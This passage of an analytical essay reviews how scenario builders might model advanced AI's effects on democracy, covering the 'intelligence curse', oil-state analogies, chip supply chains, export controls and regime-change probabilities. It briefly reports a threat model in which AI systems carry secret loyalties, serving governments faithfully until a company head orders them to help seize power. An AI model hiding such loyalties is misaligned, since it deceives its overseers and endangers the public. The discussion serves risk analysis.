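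The writers also disagree about how likely the outcome is. Drago and Laine consider the intelligence curse the default result of labour-replacing AI. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a similar future, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but calls it a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome that would be very harmful. None of them can estimate the probability from past cases, because no government has yet been able to do without most of its people.

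Growing prosperity could hide a decline in rulers' dependence on their people. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they live well but have less and less say in decisions. Labour now receives about 60% of American national income. If output grew twentyfold while people's share fell to 6%, their total income would still double. If a scenario used living standards to measure political health, this outcome would count as a success, even if elections no longer affected what the government did.

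### Which premises have evidence behind them

The argument needs AI to weaken several different constraints, and they need not weaken at the same time.

| Group | How it constrains rulers | What would remove the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and taxpayers | They can strike, and the state needs their taxes | AI companies produce most goods and pay most taxes |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders or overthrow the government | Autonomous weapons and surveillance systems do their work |
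| Officials | They can delay or expose illegal orders | Obedient AI runs the agencies |
| Crowds | They can threaten a revolt | The police foresee protests and stop them early |
| Voters | They can remove leaders at elections | Nobody enforces the result against a leader who refuses to go |

The first premise, about why rulers serve people, has the most support. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education because their economies needed it, and democracy followed about two generations later. Drago and Laine give a military example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a study by McInnes and colleagues. A small elite of charioteers dominated when weapons were made of bronze, because bronze was too scarce to arm anyone else. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and power and wealth then became less concentrated. These cases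 fit the premise, but each has other possible explanations, such as American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan.

Governments also look after people for reasons other than needing or fearing them. Pensioners do little paid work and few would be much use in a revolt, yet rich democracies spend heavily on pensions, partly because pensioners vote. A population without jobs could in principle protect itself by voting too, but its votes would count only as long as someone made defeated leaders leave office.

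No government has replaced most of its soldiers and officials with AI, so the premise that AI could do these jobs is untested. The facial-recognition study in the previous section found that police purchases of AI reduced unrest in China, but human officers still made the arrests. Drago and Laine expect robotics to lag behind software, which would leave people with physical work for some time.

Even a small number of essential workers can have great power. In 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the country's exports, which helped to bring down the Shah. Iran was a rentier state, but its income depended on the work of a few tens of thousands of people. A government that got its income from AI might depend in the same way on the technicians who run power stations and data centres. But it would only need to keep those technicians content, and could neglect everyone else.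 Its dependence on them would therefore protect the whole population only if they took the population's side.

Tax data could give an early sign that governments are starting to rely on AI for revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while Drago and Laine estimate that oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They suggest watching whether the revenue of rich countries comes to resemble that of resource-dependent states. The signal would be ambiguous, because a democracy that taxed AI companies heavily to support its citizens would show the same change.

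### Whether people would resist

The premise about competition leaves little room for politics, and Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse, such as rich companies buying influence and becoming richer, but ignore feedback that would slow it, such as a backlash. They also assume that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere, although European welfare states, for instance, might cushion job losses, and the Chinese government could control how companies deploy AI.

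Jedlička cites English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise, because many are highly skilled professionals. He also expects two opposing blocs to form, one that lives off the AI industry and one that has lost work or autonomy to it.

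The English case is discouraging because the government sent in troops and the machines stayed. But the screenwriters won restrictions on AI because studios still needed them to write. Strikes work best before employers can replace the strikers, so people who expect to lose their jobs have to act while they still have them. Jedlička thinks they might, because the expectation of advanced AI could set off major conflict before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that each attempt to resist would meet pressure from elsewhere. For example, a government that protected jobs would face lobbying from AI companies and competition from states that did not protect them.

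A scenario can therefore make the opposite mistake from Global Trends. The sign of this mistake is that people lose their jobs, income and rights but don't strike, riot or vote for a new party. If the writer believes resistance would fail, the story should show people resisting and who defeats them.

### Norway, ownership and AI that can refuse

Norway is the usual counterexample to the claim that institutions weaken once a government has another source of income. It had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil, with a capable civil service and an active press. It has since saved its oil income in a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept the example but consider it hard to copy. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite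 democratic did not.

If AI income works like oil income, the strength of a country's institutions when the money arrives matters a great deal. The writer of a scenario set in the United States would then have to decide whether Congress recovers its power over the president before AI companies become the government's main source of revenue.

Norway is only a partial test. Norwegians still staff their army, ministries and companies, and most state revenue comes from sources other than oil. Norway's experience shows that a healthy democracy can handle a windfall, but not what happens when the state no longer needs its citizens for anything.

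A similar public fund could own shares in AI companies and pay citizens an income to replace lost wages. But shares, like votes, are legal claims, and are worth something only if judges, officials and soldiers enforce them against a ruler who would rather keep the money. The replies based on ownership and on voting therefore both depend on who carries out the law once AI can do it.

Davidson says in the ECPS interview that governments must not replace officials with systems that obey every instruction. An AI that refused illegal orders would restore the check that human officials now provide, and it would have no career or family to protect. But a ruler planning to break the law would want to remove the refusals first. Independent inspectors would need access to the systems, and the power to stop their use, before the refusals were removed.

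AI might also strengthen citizens. Davidson hopes it will continually tell governments what people want and help people judge what their governments do. This would help most where a government still has to listen to its people, because better information alone gives them no bargaining power. To give people that power, Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and to spread it widely. They admit that widespread AI could also help terrorists, and that an attack would give governments a reason to centralise control, so they also want better defences against such attacks. It is also untested whether people with AI tools would stay competitive with AI working alone. If they did not, companies would have little reason to keep employing them.

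### When companies hold the decisive systems

General foresight usually treats the state as the main actor and companies as partners, problems or sources of tax revenue. The National Intelligence Council mentions that companies and other nonstate actors could displace governments as the main providers of welfare and security, but it does not build a scenario on this.

The people who can instruct the most advanced AI systems might be company managers. Davidson describes to ECPS how this could happen without the public noticing. People can see new data centres and protest against them, but software improvements need no new buildings. A company might also use its best systems only to develop better ones, because selling access would take computing power away from research. A few hundred or a few thousand people could then control a technology that the rest of society hardly knew about. *AI-Enabled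 Coups* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, adds the danger that a company head could have systems built with secret loyalties, so that they serve a government faithfully until he orders them to help him seize power.

Governments have strong defences against AI companies. They can pass laws, cut off electricity, arrest managers and take over data centres, and the companies cannot easily hide the land, power and chips they need. These defences are weaker if the police and the army run on a company's own models, and they work only if the government wants to use them. Jedlička describes the leading American companies, their investors and government agencies as a single "tech-industrial complex" whose members depend on one another. If so, the danger to voters may come from an alliance between company and government, which a scenario about a contest between the two would miss.

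Company heads also depend on people. Drago and Laine note that technology companies pay high salaries because they need scarce skills. Engineers with those skills can also resign, leak documents or refuse to build something. If AI takes over the research, engineers will no longer constrain company heads in this way, much as a human civil service might no longer constrain heads of state.

Sentences such as "China develops AGI" or "the United States deploys it" treat the state as the unit of analysis. A reader can replace the country with the organisation that would hold the system and see whether the plot still works. If it does not, the scenario has to explain how the government gained control, and over whom. The Centre for Future Generations' Silicon Blackmail passes this test because companies openly hold the power in it.

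### Whether regimes still change back

The National Intelligence Council accepts that democracy's decline may be part of a long cycle. It observes that big ideological shifts have historically followed catastrophes such as a major war or an economic collapse, when people become more willing to accept bold changes. On this view, a bad regime is unlikely to last for ever, because a crisis will eventually discredit it.

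The events that end autocracies have always involved human weaknesses, such as a dictator dying without an agreed heir, his allies falling out, or soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd. In *AGI and Lock-in*, which the research group Forethought dates to October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove such weaknesses. Software does not age, so goals stored in an AI system could outlive the people who chose them. Many copies of the system could check one another for errors or tampering. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution built on such systems and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

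The essay describes what would be technically possible and does not predict that anyone will do it. Such an institution would require solving the alignment problem, which nobody has done yet. It could have any goals, so a constitution that protected free elections could become as hard to reverse as a dictatorship, though it might also make permanent some mistakes that later generations would want to correct.

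A scenario that counts on democracy returning assumes that the annual rate of transition from autocracy stays well above zero. AI could make that assumption useless for planning even if lock-in were imperfect. To use invented rates, an autocracy with a 2% chance of ending each year lasts 50 years on average. If AI cut that chance to 0.01%, the average would be 10,000 years.

Foreign rivals could keep the rate up. Drago and Laine expect AI to advance more slowly than the fastest scenarios suggest and to leave several powers in competition, so a locked-in regime could still lose a war or fall behind. But competition would not necessarily bring back democracy. If states that ignored their people proved stronger, the surviving rivals would tend to ignore theirs too.

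A recovery that nobody causes is a sign that a scenario is based on a cyclical view. The writer may call it a wave, a swing of the pendulum or a renaissance, or say that the regime "eventually" collapsed. A reader can ask which people brought the regime down and why its AI systems did not stop them. Scenarios in which a dictatorship is permanent as soon as it takes power should also explain how it survives its founder's death, tampering with its AI systems, and pressure from abroad.

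## Rebuilding two Global Trends scenarios for advanced AI

Renaissance of Democracies and Separate Silos are the only scenarios in *Global Trends 2040* that mention AI, and the politics of both would work without it. Adapting them to advanced AI takes six steps:

1. Split the story into variables that can change separately.
2. Decide whether regime type is an axis, a driver or an outcome.
3. List the countries whose politics matter to the story and the regime classes each could be in.
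4. Remove combinations that contradict themselves.
5. Set annual rates for changes of regime.
6. Choose signposts that would show which version is coming closer.

A scenario builder could instead write the stories first and list their assumptions afterwards, as Pavel and colleagues did for RAND. This often makes the stories livelier, but the things the writer takes for granted tend to go unquestioned. For instance, none of RAND's eight stories shows a democracy losing its elections.

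### Splitting up the renaissance

In the original scenario, open societies make breakthroughs, the breakthroughs bring growth, growth restores trust, and other countries copy those societies. An AI version can replace the breakthroughs with the arrival of advanced AI and treat each of the other causal links as a separate assumption that may or may not hold. In the table, "host" means the country where the leading AI developer is headquartered, currently the United States.

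| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Arrival of advanced AI | In 3 years; in 15 years |
| Main source of the host's lead | Openness; chips and capital |
| Host's regime when advanced AI arrives | Liberal democracy; electoral democracy; autocracy |
| Public trust in the host's government | Recovers; does not recover |
| Other countries | Copy the host's democracy; do not copy it |

A simpler set of scenarios would have one variable, whether the renaissance happens. If the builder then found evidence against a single link, such as the one from growth to trust, they would have to ignore it or give up the whole story.

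Regime type works best here as an outcome. The council made it a driver, but there is little evidence that openness explains the American lead in AI, and scenarios that assume that claim can't be used to test it. The second variable still gives regime type a causal role in half of the combinations. The main alternative is to make regime type an axis, with separate groups of scenarios for a democratic host and an autocratic one. That suits a government that wants to prepare for both, but it leaves out how a democratic host could become autocratic.

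### Countries and combinations

A country belongs on the list if changing its regime would change the story. The United States qualifies as the host. China matters as the main rival, but it can remain a closed autocracy throughout the three-year version. The 15-year version should include a variant in which China opens up. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria, which join the revival in the original scenario, matter only for the last variable. Each country should have a starting class with a source and a date, such as V-Dem's for 2025.

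The host has three possible classes instead of V-Dem's four. Electoral and closed autocracy count as one class because the story depends on whether voters can still remove the government. Someone studying repression in detail would keep them separate.

The five variables give 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. Two rules remove ten of them:

- Other countries cannot copy the host's democracy if the host has become an autocracy. This removes eight combinations.
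- Openness cannot remain the main source of the lead for 15 years in a country that has become an autocracy. This removes two more.

The second rule doesn't apply to a three-year scenario, because laboratories and universities can keep benefiting from past openness for a while. It is also debatable in a 15-year scenario if the regime changes near the end, so a cautious scenario builder might keep those two combinations.

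Scenario writers should discard a combination only if it is contradictory, not merely because it is unlikely. For example, the United States could return to liberal democracy within three years, since it lost that status in a single year.

Exclusion rules also need to use the same definitions as the variables. The Centre for Future Generations defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year in its list of parameters, but as at least one year in an exclusion rule. The rule excludes combinations with a narrow lead, a clear front-runner (a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors), and no international safety agreement. Under the first definition, this makes sense if the front-runner is American. Under the second, a narrow lead and a clear front-runner are compatible, so the rule has no basis. The rule fixes three of the nine yes-or-no parameters, so it affects up to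 64 of the 512 combinations.

Thirty-eight separate stories are too many to use, so the builder has to group them. Grouping them by the host's regime reveals one that the council omitted, in which the leading country keeps its companies, chips and researchers, but voters can no longer remove the government by the time advanced AI arrives. Six of the remaining combinations fit this story.

### Whether the host is still a democracy

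The table estimates how likely that story is. It uses the cumulative formula for annual rates to calculate the chance that the host has stopped being an electoral democracy by the time advanced AI arrives, not counting a return to liberal democracy. It gives equal weight to a fast arrival, after three years, and a slow one, after 15 years. All the inputs, including the rates, dates and weights, are illustrative.

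| Annual rate | Fast, 3 years | Slow, 15 years | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in both cases | 3.0% | 14.0% | 8.5% |
| 5% in both cases | 14.3% | 53.7% | 34.0% |
| 5% if fast, 1% if slow | 14.3% | 14.0% | 14.1% |

The lower rate is slightly below the 1.4% a year at which democracies have broken down since 1900. The higher rate is between 1.4% and the 12.6% for democracies already in decline, a group in which V-Dem now includes the United States. A scenario builder could use one best guess instead of two rates, but then readers wouldn't see how much the answer depends on the rate.

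When both cases have the same rate, a fast arrival protects democracy because less can happen in three years than in 15. In the last row, AI raises the rate only if it arrives fast, perhaps because a leader can replace reluctant officials before courts and legislatures adapt. The shorter time then no longer protects the host, and the dispute about timelines no longer affects the average much. Moving the weight on the fast case from 10% to 90% leaves the average at about 14%. With a 5% rate in both cases, the same change lowers it from 49.7% to 18.2%.

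The assumption in the last row is questionable, because a slow timeline also ends with years in which AI is very capable. If the rate is 1% for 12 years and 5% for the last three, the chance in the slow case is 1 − 0.99¹² × 0.95³, or 24.0%, which again makes the slow case the riskier one.

The formula also ignores recovery. A democracy could break down in year four and return in year ten. If h is the annual rate of breakdown and r the annual rate of recovery, the chance that the country is an autocracy after T years is

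h / (h + r) × [1 − (1 − h − r)^T]

If both rates are 5%, this gives 39.7% after 15 years instead of 53.7%, but the three-year figure barely changes. The difference shrinks if AI makes autocracies harder to remove, because r then approaches zero.

The calculation also keeps the host fixed, as the renaissance story requires. Suppose instead that a Chinese developer has a 20% chance of leading in 15 years. If China is still an autocracy and the American rate is 1% a year, the chance of an autocratic host rises from 14.0% to 31.2%. A scenario builder should report the chance of a Chinese lead separately, because losing the lead and losing democracy require different policies.

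### The tension in Separate Silos

In the National Intelligence Council's Separate Silos scenario, countries cannot attract foreign talent or maintain international research, and "technological innovation atrophies". Yet advances in AI, energy and 3D printing help make the blocs economically viable. It is odd that innovation withers while AI, the most demanding technology of the period, keeps improving.

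The two statements can be reconciled for ordinary AI. A factory can become more efficient for years by adopting old inventions, so the blocs could be using AI that companies developed before the borders closed. This explanation doesn't work for advanced AI, because a bloc whose AI could do most research would have little need for foreign scientists, and its innovation need not wither. A bloc without such AI can't rely on it to stay viable. The scenario builder therefore has to decide which blocs could build advanced AI, which depends heavily on chips.

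No bloc in the council's scenario clearly contains every step of advanced chipmaking. Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* describes an industry in which the leading firms for each step are in different economies.

| Step | Main holders today | Bloc in Separate Silos |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and other US firms; Huawei in China | United States; China |
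| Advanced manufacturing | TSMC in Taiwan; Samsung in South Korea | Not stated |
| Advanced memory | Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea | Not stated |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML in the Netherlands | EU |

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells them. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers. These suppliers include German makers of optics and lasers. The light source comes from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013. If the United States and the EU stopped trading, Europe might struggle to build new machines, and American chipmakers would have to rely on the ones they already had.

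### How far China could get alone

China has the most complete domestic chip industry of America's rivals in the scenario, but it is still far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's output amounts to less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. About a third of Huawei's chips also rely on foreign memory that the company has stockpiled or smuggled.

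If Huawei can use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory that feeds data to the processor very quickly), its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which together give it nearly 200 times as much computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in memory to shrink to 11 times by 2028, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow to nine times. That would still leave a total gap of about 100 times, so more memory alone would not let China catch up.

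Lithography is the other bottleneck. The AI Futures Project uses ASML's history to estimate how long China would need to make advanced chips with its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. The industry took 23 years from starting commercial EUV development in 1997 to producing 5-nanometre chips with it in 2020. Adding 23 years to 2015, when China made EUV a national goal, gives 2038, while counting from 2021, when its serious efforts began, gives 2044. Matching China's present prototype to similar ASML machines from 2006 to 2008 gives 2037 to 2039. For an older method, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), the same approach gives 2032 to 2038 for large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips.

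These dates come from the history of one company. China could be faster because it knows which approaches worked, employs former ASML engineers and has generous state funding. It could be slower because its suppliers have much less experience. Better AI could also speed up the research, though much of the work still requires physical experiments.

China has since begun mass-producing its own immersion DUV machines, with five planned for 2026 and about 20 for 2027, according to The Standard's July 2026 editorial *Inclusive governance takes center stage*. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five with ASML's 130 a year. An analyst quoted by Kwang and Lee thinks the question is now whether China can make the machines reliably and get enough working chips out of them. A second, Geoffrey Williams, believes China can build a self-sufficient industry and that Western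 governments can no longer stop it.

But a bloc does not have to match Nvidia to build advanced AI. Using only domestic memory of this kind, Huawei could produce the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2028. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second at a precision common in training. If all those chips worked on one model for 100 days at 40% of full speed, they would perform about

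10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁷ calculations.

That is about 7.5 times the Centre for Future Generations' estimate for Grok 3, but far below 10²⁹, which the centre, drawing on Epoch AI, treats as an upper bound for 2030. Nobody knows how much computing power advanced AI would need. China would also need chips to run the finished system. Even a system that could do most intellectual work would be of limited economic use if China had only enough chips to run it for a few ministries and laboratories.

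Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage* takes the success of recent Chinese models as a sign that efficiency can make up for weaker hardware. That success is evidence that chip counts are not decisive, but it does not show how a closed bloc would perform, because Chinese developers still use foreign chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete the run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's.

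### Export controls and the shape of the blocs

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) mentions a Singapore-based company that sells Chinese companies computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this access.

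Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) summarises the rule. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is the computing power of roughly 760 H100s. If a data centre won't say enough about its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knew. The rule also extends licence requirements to most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that chips will be passed on. It formally ends the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had sorted countries into tiers.

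These controls bring the world a little closer to Separate Silos, but they don't divide it by regime type. Brazil, a democracy, now needs licences for most advanced chips, while officials review most licence applications for the United Arab Emirates, a closed autocracy, with a presumption of approval. Brazil and Indonesia both join the democratic revival in the council's story. An AI version of either scenario should therefore not assume that democracies get chips and autocracies don't.

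The rule could change after public comments, and the department will judge data-centre applications case by case. Export controls should therefore be a variable in a scenario for 2040, not fixed at the rule in force in late 2026.

### Two versions of Separate Silos

The main variable is whether the rival blocs can build advanced AI. Regime type again works best as an outcome, because governments in the council's scenario already mix democratic and authoritarian elements in response to insecurity. Using regime type as an axis would be reasonable for a study of trade between democratic and autocratic blocs, but it would be little help in understanding what AI does inside them.

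The countries that matter are the United States, China, India, Russia and any other country that controls a step in chipmaking. This adds Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, though the council names none of them in the scenario. V-Dem rates countries, not blocs, so the EU has no regime class of its own. The builder should instead follow the member states that decide on EU exports.

**Silos with advanced AI.** At least two rival blocs obtain enough chips, either because China masters lithography and memory by the late 2030s or because better methods make weaker chips sufficient. Innovation recovers inside these blocs because AI does the work of the missing foreign researchers. A government, democratic or not, then loses much less by closing its borders. Governments have already expanded surveillance, and AI now lets them depend less on workers and officials, so their mixed regimes could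 become lasting autocracies. Countries without advanced AI depend on a bloc leader for it and find it hard to leave the bloc. The scenario builder also needs a new reason for the council's claim that the large militaries avoid direct conflict, since a bloc that is falling behind might prefer to attack early.

**Silos without advanced AI.** The breakup of trade separates chip designers, chip manufacturers and the makers of chipmaking equipment, and no bloc can replace what it has lost. Existing chips wear out, and governments ration computing power. AI still helps the economy, but only through wider use of models built before the split. Innovation declines as the council described, prices rise, and rulers still need people to work and fight. Most of the original scenario's political reasoning still applies. Repression can still increase, because facial recognition takes far less computing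 power than running an economy.

The weak point of the version without advanced AI is the breakup among allies. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all gain from trading with one another, and today's export controls mostly unite them against China. The scenario therefore needs a cause for the breakup, such as a war over Taiwan or a bitter transatlantic trade dispute.

On present facts, a third possibility is that an American-led bloc that keeps its allies builds advanced AI long before the others. If a large lead brings dominance, the others may not survive as independent blocs, so this possibility belongs in a separate scenario.

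Timing rules out some combinations. In the original scenario, the blocs form in the early 2030s. If advanced AI arrives within three years, it exists before the split, and governments could copy or steal the finished models. "Silos without advanced AI" therefore fits only the slow timeline, unless the scenario builder makes the split happen earlier. "Silos with advanced AI" fits both timelines, but under the fast one the important question is who has the chips to run the models.

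The two versions also need different rates, because using the same rates would assume that advanced AI makes no difference to politics. For illustration, a democracy might face a 1% annual risk of breakdown without advanced AI and 5% with it. Over the ten years from 2030 to 2040, the risk of breakdown would then be 9.6% without advanced AI and 40.1% with it. An autocracy might have a 2% annual chance of becoming a democracy without advanced AI and 0.1% with it, which gives 18.3% and 1.0% over the decade.

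### Choosing signposts

A signpost is useful if it is much more likely in one version than in the other. Suppose a scenario builder considers the two versions of Separate Silos equally likely, and an event has a 60% probability in the first and 20% in the second. If the event happens, the first version's probability rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. If the event were equally likely in both versions, the probability would stay at 50%, even if the event were dramatic.

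The thresholds and dates below are illustrative.

| Signpost | What it would support |
|---|---|
| V-Dem classes the United States as an autocracy in any edition up to 2030 | The renaissance's host is no longer a democracy |
| The American governing party loses the 2028 presidential election and hands over power | The host is still a democracy |
| By 2032, a Chinese chipmaker mass-produces 7-nanometre chips with Chinese lithography machines | Silos with advanced AI |
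| By 2030, a model trained only on Chinese-made chips comes within a year of the American frontier | Silos with advanced AI |
| By 2032, the United States and the Netherlands restrict sales of chipmaking machines or their parts to each other | Silos without advanced AI |

Announcements are poor signposts. In December 2023, a shareholder of SMEE, a Chinese lithography company, declared online that the company had developed a 28-nanometre machine, but the post soon disappeared. The AI Futures Project recommends watching whether chipmakers install domestic machines in their factories and produce wafers with them. This evidence comes late, so a scenario builder who needs earlier warning could follow orders for the machines or the targets in China's five-year plans, and accept more false alarms.

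### A checklist for someone else's set

A reader can find most of the faults below without knowing how the builders worked.

| Check | Visible fault |
|---|---|
| Does each term keep one meaning? | A "narrow lead" is under a year in one place and over a year in another |
| Does regime type do any work? | The title mentions democracies, but the plot would be the same if they were autocracies |
| Does each important country have a regime class, with a source and date? | The set speaks only of "democracies" and "autocracies" |
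| Can the claims in one story all be true? | Innovation withers while a new technology rescues the economy |
| Could the named actor build the AI? | A bloc develops advanced AI, and nobody explains where its chips come from |
| Does every probability have a period? | A "5% risk" could mean 5% a year or 5% in total |
| Do the regimes and rates fit the timeline? | No country changes its regime in 20 years, and the story gives no reason |
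| Could the signposts tell the scenarios apart? | They have no dates or thresholds, or would appear in every scenario |
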